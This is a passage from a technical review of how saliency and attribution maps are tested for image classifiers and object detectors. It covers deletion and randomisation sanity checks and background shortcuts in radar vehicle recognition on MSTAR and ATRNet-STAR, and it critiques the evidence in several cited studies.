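One remedy is retraining, as in a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues (2019) that Petsiuk and colleagues cite. The evaluator blanks out the most salient pixels in all the training and test images, trains a new network on them and measures how far its accuracy falls. Blank patches are no longer unfamiliar inputs, because the new network was trained on them. But this network may learn to use the tank's shadow once the turret is blanked out, in which case its accuracy would stay high even if the original network relied on the turret. A blank patch in the shape of a tank could also reveal the class. Retraining detectors takes a lot of computation,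 since comparing four methods at five levels of deletion would require 20 training runs.

Nieradzik and colleagues instead change every pixel by the smallest possible amount. Their test has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's loss L, which measures its error, at every pixel x.
2. Change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that increases the loss: x* = x + sign(∂L/∂x)/255.
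3. Restore the original pixels in order of saliency and record how quickly the score recovers. A larger area under the curve is better.

The altered image looks the same to a person, and its brightness values have almost the same distribution as the original's. The score rose or stayed level in 97% of the steps, and noise scored lowest in all 15 combinations. SmoothGrad had the best average, at 0.562, followed by plain gradients at 0.544. Grad-CAM scored 0.477 and noise 0.281.

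However, the design favours gradient methods. Restoring one pixel lowers the loss by roughly |∂L/∂x|/255, so ranking pixels by gradient is approximately the best possible order, and the plain gradient map was almost certain to do well. The test also measures sensitivity to tiny changes, and a saturated network may be insensitive to small changes in a turret even if it needs the turret to classify the target. Because the test requires gradients, it can't be used on a commercial black box. Nieradzik and colleagues tested only classifiers. For a detector, the loss would have to refer to the explained box, and the evaluator would still have to match boxes from step to step.

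### Randomisation tests

Randomisation tests change the network and keep the image the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two of these tests for classifiers. In the model test, the evaluator replaces the trained weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output back, and makes a new map at each stage. In the data test, the evaluator shuffles the training labels and trains a second network until it has memorised them, so it can only guess on new images. If the map barely changes in either test, it can't show what the original network learned from its data.

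Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient as usual, except that it sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass reaches a ReLU. Its maps look sharp, but Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised. They compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which can trace an object's outline convincingly without a network.

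With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But the signs of the values, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, stopped matching those in the original map almost as soon as the randomisation began. Someone who looked only at the strength of the colours could have missed this change.

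Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that when maps look alike before and after a network is randomised, the reason may be the images more than the method. If a picture contains a single digit on a black background, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, so both maps may be right to highlight it.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the picture. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from a fixed group of classes that included the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passes this test, as plain gradients do. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

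Their examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but for images like the failing cases, the maps still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Radar chips are such images, because each shows one vehicle in the centre of fairly uniform ground. A fairer test would use scenes with a tank beside a lorry and check whether the map for the tank stops highlighting the lorry only after training.

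### Does the detector matter more than the method?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the randomisation tests to detectors. They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the more recent one-stage detector EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO. They randomised 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the weight variables, starting from the last layers, and explained both the class and the box coordinates.

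They then judged by eye how the maps for 15 randomly chosen detections had changed once all the weights were random. Each combination of detector and method gained or lost a point on six questions:

- Does the map avoid behaving like an edge detector?
- Does it avoid highlighting only the explained object?
- Does it spread to more than one object?
- Does its texture change?
- Is it free of artefacts such as grids and sharp parallel lines?
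- Does the range of its values change?

A combination that passed at least one question received an extra point, so the maximum was 7.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

SSD lost points because its maps behaved like edge detectors after randomisation. Faster R-CNN produced checkerboard patterns. A common cause is a convolution with a window three pixels wide that moves across the image two pixels at a time. Neighbouring windows overlap at every second pixel, so the backward pass delivers gradient twice to those pixels and once to the pixels between them. The grid comes from the layout of the layers, so it persists whatever the weights are.

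The checkerboard also distorted the numerical comparison of maps, for which Padmanabhan and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM is high when two images have similar local patterns. For guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN, it stayed high after randomisation because both maps contained a grid, even though the grid had shifted across the image. An evaluator using SSIM alone could not have told whether a map still showed the object or just the grid.

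Padmanabhan and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that the ability to explain a detection depends more on the detector than on the method. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLU, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and becomes the plain gradient, which had already passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. The table's first two columns therefore compare different methods on different detectors. Integrated gradients is the same method on every detector, and its scores are 7, 5 and 5. This 2-point gap between detectors is smaller than the 4-point gap between methods on Faster R-CNN.

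The sample is also small for scores of this kind. Each answer in the table records what most of the 15 detections showed. If 60% of all detections had a certain trait, it would still appear in fewer than half of a random sample of 15 about one time in five, and each answer that flips changes the total by 2 points. The answers are also subjective, and the paper doesn't describe a second scorer or any attempt to hide which detector produced each map. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation set is limited and attribute this to computing time.

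The paper also reports its results inconsistently. According to the results section, all the methods pass the model test, but according to the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. Yet the data test described in the paper used a different detector, an SSD with a VGG-16 backbone, trained on sonar images of marine debris. A second copy of that detector was trained on random class labels and noisy boxes until its average precision on the training images reached 80%. None of the methods failed this test, but for some objects the maps differed only in intensity and texture, and Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend running the checks separately for each class.

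All four methods need gradients, and two of the faults, the checkerboard and the dependence on ReLU, arise in the backward pass. Masking methods such as D-RISE have no backward pass, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that D-RISE maps became unintelligible when they randomised a detector's weights. A low score in the table is therefore a reason to use another method on Faster R-CNN, not to treat the detector as impossible to explain.

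In clearer cases, the same formula behaves differently on different networks. In the YOLOv3 used by Petsiuk and colleagues, each grid in the final layer holds one kind of output for many candidate boxes. Grad-CAM ends up displaying one such grid, so it highlights every person in the picture when the analyst asks about one of them. Nieradzik and colleagues compared the maps that different explanation methods produced for 1,000 photographs. The average correlation between maps was 0.48 for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but only 0.22 for ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer one. The choice of method therefore made more difference on the newer network, although a low correlation doesn't show which maps were wrong.

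Differences between detectors can also be noise. Andres and colleagues applied D-RISE to four sizes of YOLOv8, trained for the same task:

| Size of YOLOv8 | D-Deletion (lower is better) | Pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.093 | 91% |
| Small | 0.229 | 74% |
| Medium | 0.044 | 94% |
| Large | 0.157 | 83% |

The scores differ by a factor of five, but the differences don't correspond to network size. With 18 test images, a few odd detections could produce this pattern, and so could the random starting weights of each training run.

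Few studies compare explanations between convolutional and transformer detectors. In Yamauchi and colleagues' tests on COCO, D-RISE had almost the same deletion score on DETR as on Faster R-CNN. Xiang and colleagues designed EIVE for detection transformers, and it can't be used for such a comparison because it needs attention weights, which convolutional detectors lack.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the same tests on convolutional and transformer detectors. A useful study would train several copies of each detector on the same images from different starting weights, explain the same objects at similar detection strengths, and include at least one masking method. If the results for two copies of DETR differed as much as the results for DETR and Faster R-CNN, the architecture would not be the cause of the difference.

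### Bright vehicles on dull ground

An attribution map can change when the network's weights change and still depend mostly on the image. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested how much attribution depends on what a network has learned and how much on whatever stands out in the image. They trained convolutional classifiers to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so a classifier could use it as a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

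The first group of networks did rely on the shortcut. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. If attribution maps reveal shortcuts, these networks' maps should have given the watermark much more importance than the other networks' maps did.

Clark and colleagues applied integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two versions of LRP to three groups of networks. The explanations hardly showed whether a network had learned the watermark in the images as a shortcut or as an irrelevant mark. With every method and in every group, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Across the three groups, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance,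 while how the networks had learned to treat it explained 2% to 3%. An edge filter that used no network reacted to the watermark in much the same way.

The second group provides the strongest evidence, because its maps highlighted the watermark even though the watermark made little difference to its accuracy. Its AUROC was about 0.89 on all three versions of the photographs. Clark and colleagues note a possible explanation: a network may have to process a watermark in order to discount it and detect the animal underneath. Even so, an analyst looking at the maps could not have told these networks from the ones that used the shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks gave the mark even more importance, but their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the first version, so the watermark may have affected their predictions, and a faithful map could then include it.

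This is partly because integrated gradients multiply the average gradient by the difference between the pixel and a black baseline. If two pixels have the same average gradient and brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, the brighter one gets nine times as much importance. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted brightness values, so that the watermark had low values instead of high ones. Accuracy stayed about the same. With Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered, and with integrated gradients it did so for the first two groups of networks. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond to edges more than to brightness.

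A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images, using 30,000 COCO photographs of animals and vehicles. Every method except deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness channel in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had indicated the class during training.

In target recognition, a map that highlights a bright vehicle on dull ground is therefore weak evidence that the detector relies on the vehicle. A hot engine in a thermal image or the bright points of a tank in a radar image would probably stand out on the map even if the detector did not rely on them. On snow, where a dark vehicle sits on bright ground, the map could highlight the ground instead. Hogan and Aouf's DetDSHAP map marked bright patches of snow as misleading the detector. Those patches may have stood out partly because they were bright, although Clark and colleagues did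 not test DetDSHAP.

They also did not test detectors, transformers, Grad-CAM or masking methods, and they left every method at its default settings. D-RISE should be less vulnerable, because a bright rock that has no effect on the detection gets an average score however bright it is. But blacking out a bright region changes the image more than blacking out a dark one, so masking methods may still be affected.

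An analyst can test the explanations of a particular detector without retraining it. One test is to invert the image, add a step that inverts it back before it reaches the detector, and explain the combined system. Every detection stays the same, so any change in the explanation map comes from the explanation method. Another test is to paste a bright patch next to the vehicle. If the map highlights the patch but the detection strength and the box stay the same, the map is probably responding to brightness.

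The pointing and deletion tests are unlikely to reveal this fault when the vehicle is the brightest thing in view. A map that copied the image's brightness would put its most salient pixel on the vehicle, and removing the brightest pixels first would soon destroy the detection. Evaluators could include such a map as a baseline, as Nieradzik and colleagues did with noise and edges, and count only how much a method improves on it.

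## Training data and reliance on the background

A network can recognise a tank partly by the grass it stands on. Researchers have measured this best in radar vehicle recognition, where published vehicle outlines and bounding boxes let them remove either the vehicle or its surroundings from an image. Nearly all the models in these studies are chip classifiers, so the findings may not apply to detectors that search whole scenes.

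### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

MSTAR, the older of the two main benchmarks, shows ten types of military vehicle on flat grass. US military researchers collected it in the 1990s, and more than half of all studies of radar ATR still use it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Networks now score about 99% on its standard test.

Clutter could identify a class if each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, because the patch behind a T-72 in the training images would reappear in the test images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, cites two papers, from 2004 and 2005, in which Schumacher and co-workers found identical clutter in the training and test images. The collection records that might explain this are not public.

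Li and colleagues measured one such cue, the signal-to-clutter ratio:

SCR = 20 × log₁₀(average brightness of the vehicle / average brightness of the clutter)

A vehicle four times as bright as its surroundings has a brightness ratio of 12 decibels. In MSTAR, this ratio differs between classes, but each class has nearly the same ratio in the training and test data. A network can therefore narrow down the class by comparing the brightness of the grass with that of the vehicle. The grass may also have a recognisable texture.

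Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. A radar on a drone recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. The images cover two radar bands, four polarisations and four depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down), and the vehicles sit off-centre in the chips. The dataset has 194,324 images, although Shaya points out that this total counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

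Its official tests include a random split and a scene split. The random split puts 70% of all chips in the training set and the rest in the test set. The scene split uses sandstone and bare soil for training and the city, factory and woodland for testing. Of the ten classifiers Liu and colleagues tried, the best reached 96.4% on the random split, but scores on the scene split ranged from 12.9% to 33.6%.

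### Hiding regions from a trained classifier

In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to an MSTAR classifier with 97.6% accuracy. Shaya reports that they found the classifier relied on background clutter for six of the ten classes. This finding depends on Grad-CAM accurately showing which parts of the image the classifier used.

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, tested reliance more directly. They used published outlines to black out the vehicle, its shadow or the clutter, and counted how many chips a trained MSTAR classifier still classified correctly. The table shows results for all ten classes together and for three of them: the BTR-70 personnel carrier, the ZIL truck and the ZSU air defence vehicle.

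| Visible regions | All classes | BTR-70 | ZIL | ZSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% | 98% | 74% | 72% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 5% | 34% | 99% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 29% | 97% | 4% |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 6% | 36% | 99% |
| Clutter only | 23% | 70% | 97% | 4% |
| Shadow only | 16% | 2% | 48% | 4% |

The classifier needs only the vehicle to recognise the ZSU, but it recognises the BTR-70 mainly from the clutter. Its 97% score for the ZIL on clutter alone is harder to interpret. The score could mean that the classifier relies very heavily on the background, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may answer "ZIL" whenever it is unsure. It would then label a ZIL chip correctly even if the clutter contained no useful evidence.

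The black fill also affects the regions unequally. Hiding a shadow changes the image little because the shadow is already dark, while hiding the clutter changes most of the chip. Some of the drop from 98% to 33% may therefore occur because the altered image is so unusual. Belloni and colleagues propose filling the hidden regions with values that follow the clutter's distribution.

They also slid a small black square across the chips to find which areas mattered most to two networks, one trained on vehicles shifted randomly around the chip and one trained without the shifts. The first depended on compact areas such as the turret. The second seemed to rely more on the background for four classes, and its accuracy was about three points lower. The comparison rests on judging the maps by eye, but it suggests that even a simple change to the training data can make a network rely more on the vehicle.

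### Dividing the result among vehicle, shadow and clutter

It is hard to tell from Belloni and colleagues' table how much each region contributes overall. Clutter adds 13 points to a black image but 65 points when the vehicle and shadow are already visible. Shapley values settle this by averaging what a region adds over every order in which the regions could appear. For a region i, Li and colleagues use the standard formula:

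φ(i) = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of regions, |S| is the number already visible, and v is the result with only those regions visible. Three regions can be revealed in six orders. Belloni and colleagues don't report v for an entirely black chip, but the network must produce the same output for every such chip, so its accuracy would be about 10%. The table shows how many points each region then adds.

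| Order | Vehicle | Shadow | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow, clutter | 24 | −1 | 65 |
| Vehicle, clutter, shadow | 24 | 33 | 31 |
| Shadow, vehicle, clutter | 17 | 6 | 65 |
| Shadow, clutter, vehicle | 71 | 6 | 11 |
| Clutter, vehicle, shadow | 42 | 33 | 13 |
| Clutter, shadow, vehicle | 71 | 4 | 13 |
| Average | 41.5 | 13.5 | 33 |

Each row adds up to 88, the difference between 98% and 10%. The vehicle gets 47% of the total, the shadow 15% and the clutter 38%.

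Li and colleagues made the same calculation for eight networks, but measured the score of the correct class instead of accuracy and filled masked regions with faint random noise instead of black. The clutter's share ranged from 27% in AM-CNN, a network designed for radar, to 50% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network. In four of the eight networks, clutter contributed more than the vehicle. ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a developer choosing by test accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on clutter.

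Li and colleagues tested whether the signal-to-clutter ratio was a cause by brightening or dimming the clutter to give each chip a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels. The clutter's share decreased, which supports their explanation, but it remained substantial in the larger networks. They attribute the remaining share to clutter texture, which doesn't change when the brightness is rescaled.

### Training without the vehicle

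Shaya's paper, a single-author preprint, asks how well a network can do if it never sees the vehicle at all. Shaya trained and tested ConvNeXt-Small, a larger relative of ConvNeXt-Tiny, on four kinds of input:

- the full chip;
- the background only, with a square around the vehicle set to zero;
- the square only, with everything outside it set to zero;
- the mask position only, a black-and-white image that shows where the square was and nothing else.

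The square is the same size in every chip of a given test, so it doesn't indicate the vehicle's size. Its position might still indicate the class on ATRNet-STAR, where the square follows the off-centre vehicle, and Shaya used the fourth input to check for this. Shaya also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, because a very bright vehicle would otherwise have darkened its background and left a trace after its removal. The results are averages over three training runs.

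| Test | Full chip | Background only | Square only | Mask position only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | – | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, scene split | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

For the MSTAR background test, Shaya removed the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128-by-128 chip, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. The square should also cover most of the shadow. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow about 9 metres long, or roughly 45 pixels, and the square reaches 48 pixels from the centre of the chip. The tip of a taller vehicle's shadow might still show in the frame. Removing a smaller 64-pixel square raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so the information isn't concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network without pretraining reached 61.8% with the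 96-pixel square removed and 39.9% when only an 8-pixel frame remained.

ATRNet-STAR covers several scenes, but this did not remove the shortcut, perhaps partly because the dataset was split at random. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations, and the split distributes these images between the training and test sets. Even after Shaya limited training to 800 chips per class, about 65% of test chips would have at least one near-duplicate in the training set, showing the same vehicle on the same ground. The 63.3% may therefore partly reflect a network memorising particular patches of ground.

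### When the scene changes

On the scene split, the network scored 8 points higher without most of the background, and it improved in all three new scenes. Background-only accuracy was 75.6% on held-out chips from the training scenes but 6.9% on the new scenes, barely more than the 5.2% from mask position alone. What the network had learned about the background was therefore useful only in the training scenes.

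Shaya concludes that the background misleads the network. Alternatively, unfamiliar trees and buildings may cause errors even if the network never used the ground to classify vehicles. Pasting ground from one class's training images behind a vehicle of another class would help to separate the two explanations, because a network that relies on the ground should tend to predict the class the ground came from.

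The background explains only a small part of the failure. Full-chip accuracy fell by 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones, from 96.8% to 22.8%, and removing the background outside an 80-by-80-pixel square recovered 8 of those points. The square still includes some background, since about two-thirds of its area lies outside the median vehicle box of 45 by 45 pixels. The vehicle itself also looks different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and trees can block part of its echo, and that echoes from nearby trees can overlap it.

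Liu and colleagues also tested object detectors on the scene split. Faster R-CNN's mean average precision fell from 88.3% on the random split to 35.5% on the scene split, and YOLOv8's fell from 86.1% to 26.2%. In woodland, Faster R-CNN still reached 30.7%, while most of the classifiers had an accuracy below 7%. Mean average precision and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but Liu and colleagues infer that detection separates vehicles from clutter better than classification does. This is plausible, because the boxes in a detector's training data mark where the vehicle is. However, these detectors seem to have used the same small chips, and no one appears to have repeated Shaya's controls on them.

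### A network pretrained on radar images

ConvNeXt-Small was pretrained on photographs, so a network pretrained on radar images might rely more on the vehicle. Shaya tested this with SARATR-X, which its developers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR's random split, about 6 and 4 points higher than ConvNeXt. The two networks scored almost the same with full chips. On the scene split, SARATR-X scored 16.8% with full chips and 26.1% with only the square.

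Shaya infers that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. The result shows that SARATR-X can extract more class information from clutter when it has nothing else, but it may not use clutter this way when given a full chip. On the scene split, removing the background helped the two networks by similar amounts, 9.3 points for SARATR-X and 8.0 for ConvNeXt. It is safer to conclude that pretraining on radar did not eliminate reliance on the background.

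### What retraining and saliency maps can each show

Belloni and colleagues' classifier scored 34% on the vehicle alone and 23% on clutter alone, while Shaya's scored 98.5% and about 74%. Most of the difference probably comes from retraining. Shaya's networks were trained on the altered images, whereas Belloni and colleagues used them to test a network trained on whole images.

Retraining therefore measures how much information about the class a region contains, which a saliency map of one trained model can't show. If both the vehicle and the grass identify the class, one network may use the vehicle and produce a reassuring map, while a second copy with different starting weights uses the grass. Retraining on the background alone reveals the risk for both. It also detects a cue spread thinly over thousands of pixels, none of which would stand out on a map.

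But retraining creates a new network, so it can't show what the network in service uses. It also gives one result for a whole dataset, or at best for each class. An analyst who doubts a particular BTR-70 identification needs a map or a masking test of the network in service, run on that image. A map can also reveal a cue that no one suspected, whereas the experimenter must choose which region to remove before retraining.

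### Viewing angle as a shortcut

Shortcut cues can also lie outside the background. Shaya also trained ConvNeXt-Small on chips from some of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles and tested it on the others. Every training set had 230 chips per class, however many angles it covered. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. More training angles did not help. At a 15-degree gap, accuracy averaged 57.9% with one training angle and 56.3% with three. Adding a distant angle could lower accuracy because it left fewer chips from the nearer angles. For tests at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0%, and training at 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9%.

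Results were worst at the steepest angle, 60 degrees, where the best was 41.6%. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the main sources of echoes change fastest at steep angles. This is true of layover, the shift of a vehicle's top towards the radar. But shadow length changes fastest at shallow angles, from 3.7 times the vehicle's height at 15 degrees to 1.7 times at 30 degrees, so it can't explain the result. These tests used full chips, which include the ground around the vehicle. The ground also looks different from another angle, so it may account for part of the loss.

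In practice, developers may have images of most, but not all, vehicles from a given angle. Shaya simulated this by training on chips at both angles for 30 classes and at only the first angle for the other 10. Shaya did this four times, with a different group of 10 each time, to cover all 40 classes.

| First angle and test angle | Accuracy when no class has test-angle chips | Accuracy for the 10 missing classes | Missing-class chips assigned to the 30 other classes |
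|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

The missing classes did worse than they did when no class had any chips at the test angle. In the last row, about 98% of the wrong answers were among the 30 classes seen at 60 degrees, compared with about 77% expected from random errors. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat the look of a 60-degree image as a sign of those classes.

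A saliency map would probably not expose this shortcut. A steep viewing angle changes how the vehicle, the shadow and the ground all look, so the map could highlight the vehicle, as expected, even when the network named the wrong one. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but the published results give only counts of the classes the network chose. The proposed safeguard uses the viewing angle, which is available to the system, rather than confidence. The system can refer an image to an analyst whenever a candidate class has no training images from a similar angle.

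### Planting artefacts to test the maps

Researchers can test whether maps reveal shortcuts by planting one and checking whether the map highlights it. Petsiuk and colleagues did this with dots on fire hydrants, but their detector could also use the hydrant. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, criticise an earlier test for this weakness. Its designers had placed dogs and birds on different backgrounds and claimed that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could do well with the animal alone, the background alone or both, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been right. In MSTAR, too, both the vehicle and the clutter identify the class, so the fact that the clutter is informative doesn't prove that a map highlighting the vehicle is wrong.

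Zhou and colleagues removed the ambiguity with photographs of similar bird species:

1. Assign new labels at random, so that the bird carries no information about the label.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, blur or a change of hue, to part of every image in one of the two classes.
3. Train a classifier and keep it if its test accuracy exceeds 95%, which it can reach only by using the artefact.
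4. Measure how much of the map's attribution falls in the area that the artefact covers or would have covered. It should be close to 100%.

The last step includes images without the artefact, because its absence is also evidence. Of 100 networks, 70 passed the accuracy threshold. Zhou and colleagues tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none consistently came close to 100%. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have placed 40% there. The methods usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead an analyst about why a network rejected a class.

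In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the bird partly predictive of the label by preserving more of the original labels. If 80% of labels stay the same, a classifier can reach at most 80% accuracy without the artefact. For a perfect classifier, the artefact then receives at least 70% of the credit under the Shapley calculation. As the bird became more informative, SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as expected, but its attribution to the other artefacts did not.

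These classifiers worked on photographs, and no one seems to have repeated the test on radar. Clutter texture is more like blur or noise than a compact watermark, so the better watermark results are probably too optimistic a guide. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before trusting a map. For radar, one could shuffle the vehicle labels, give each new class its own type of ground, and check whether the map highlights the ground.

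### Reducing reliance on the background

The most direct remedy is to break the link between class and clutter in the training data. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, cut out each MSTAR vehicle with its shadow and put it on other ground recorded during the same programme, such as roads, trees or car parks. They selected 175 clutter chips and used separate ones for training and testing. Shaya reports that they found accuracy falls to between 50% and 60% when the test clutter changes. Swapping backgrounds gives a better test than standard MSTAR, but a pasted vehicle doesn't have the blocked or overlapping echoes of a vehicle in a real factory or wood.

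In *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) also create versions of each chip with different clutter. They penalize differences between the network's internal features for the original and altered chips, which pushes the network to ignore the change.

Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, use a second network to give the first network's vehicle features more weight and its background features less. On standard MSTAR, this raised the accuracy of four networks by 0.9 to 5.8 points, with the largest gain in VGG16, from 92.8% to 98.6%. VGG16 also improved from 96.4% to 98.4% on four classes seen at a depression angle of 30 degrees, and from 90.9% to 94.0% on unfamiliar versions of the T-72.

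None of these tests used new scenes, and higher accuracy on standard MSTAR is poor evidence of less reliance on the background, because using the background improves accuracy there. The second network is trained only on class labels, which don't identify the features that belong to the vehicle, so it could just as well increase the weight of a clutter feature that predicts the class. Repeating Belloni and colleagues' masking test before and after the change would show whether reliance on clutter had fallen.

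Attention modules are small additions that let a network strengthen some channels or locations and weaken others. Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, added three kinds to ResNet-18. Average accuracy on MSTAR rose by 0.04 to 0.40 points, or one to ten of the 2,425 test images. With random noise added to the images, the best module raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Fein-Ashley and colleagues also judged Grad-CAM maps of four images by eye and concluded that the modules directed the network towards the vehicle. Four maps are weak evidence, and the study included no new scenes.

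*Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) proposes separating vehicle and clutter features without outlines, and reports state-of-the-art accuracy on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. As with the causal method, a high score shows less reliance on the background only if the test scenes are new.

HDANet, from *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), is one remedy with a published score on real new scenes. It generates varied training images, learns to separate the vehicle from the clutter with a mask, and aligns the vehicle's features across the variations. Liu and colleagues, whose laboratory also developed HDANet, report that it scored 33.6% on the scene split, compared with 12.9% to 21.6% for the other networks that used the same kind of image. Shaya's much simpler method of blanking everything outside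 a square scored 30.8%, but it requires the vehicle's location, and the two studies trained their networks differently. ConvNeXt beat HDANet on the random split, which is the standard comparison, by 96.0% to 89.1%, but scored only 16.5% on the new scenes.

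## What happens to explanations when conditions change

Radar classifiers that did well on familiar scenes misidentified the vehicle in most image chips from new scenes. A drop in accuracy like this doesn't show whether the network still uses the same features but detects them less often, or has started to rely on different ones. A saliency map made in the new conditions may also no longer describe the network accurately.

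### Four outcomes

A heat map may show that a detector relies on the wrong evidence. The review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how Nowak and co-workers used heat maps to spot spurious predictions by a detector of bus chargers. They then used the maps to augment the training data, which made the detector more robust.

When conditions change, the network may also start relying on different parts of the image, and the map may reflect that. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on photographs whose original backgrounds had been replaced. ResNet-50's maps put about 20% more weight on the background in the pictures it misclassified than in those it classified correctly. A faithful map would show this if the new background had misled the network. But the comparison is between different pictures, so it doesn't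 prove that the network changed what it relied on in any one of them.

The map may also stop showing what the network relies on. In another of Adhikari and colleagues' examples, ResNet-50's predictions for a picture of a sofa reflected the surroundings ("lakeside", "coast"), but the Grad-CAM map for its top answer highlighted the sofa. A more certain case is the checkerboard pattern that Padmanabhan and colleagues found in maps for Faster R-CNN. The pattern persisted when they replaced the detector's weights with random ones.

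Finally, the detector may miss the object, which leaves no detection to explain. *FireRescue* (2025) shows drone images in which a small YOLOv12 detector missed several fire trucks. The Grad-CAM maps had almost no activation on the missed trucks, and the paper concludes that the detector's attention had shifted to the background. But Grad-CAM computes its map from an output score. If that score came from the trucks the detector found, the map would be blank over the missed ones whatever the reason for the miss.

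### Covering the old evidence and the new

Looking at the map can't separate these outcomes, but covering parts of the image can. Suppose a detector finds a tank in summer, and the map highlights the turret. In snow it finds the same tank with a strength of 0.6, and the map now highlights the tracks. The analyst covers each part in the snow image and runs the detector again:

| Strength with the tracks covered | Strength with the turret covered | Likely explanation |
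|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.55 | The evidence moved to the tracks and the map followed |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | The evidence is still the turret and the map is wrong |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | The detector needs both, so the map is incomplete |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | Either part is enough, or the evidence lies elsewhere |

Covering both parts at once would help settle the last case. If the snow map highlighted a fence beside the tank and covering the fence made the detector miss the tank, the detector would be relying on the wrong evidence and the map would be correctly showing that reliance. Covering any part of the image can disturb the detector, so the analyst should also cover an equally large area that neither map highlights.

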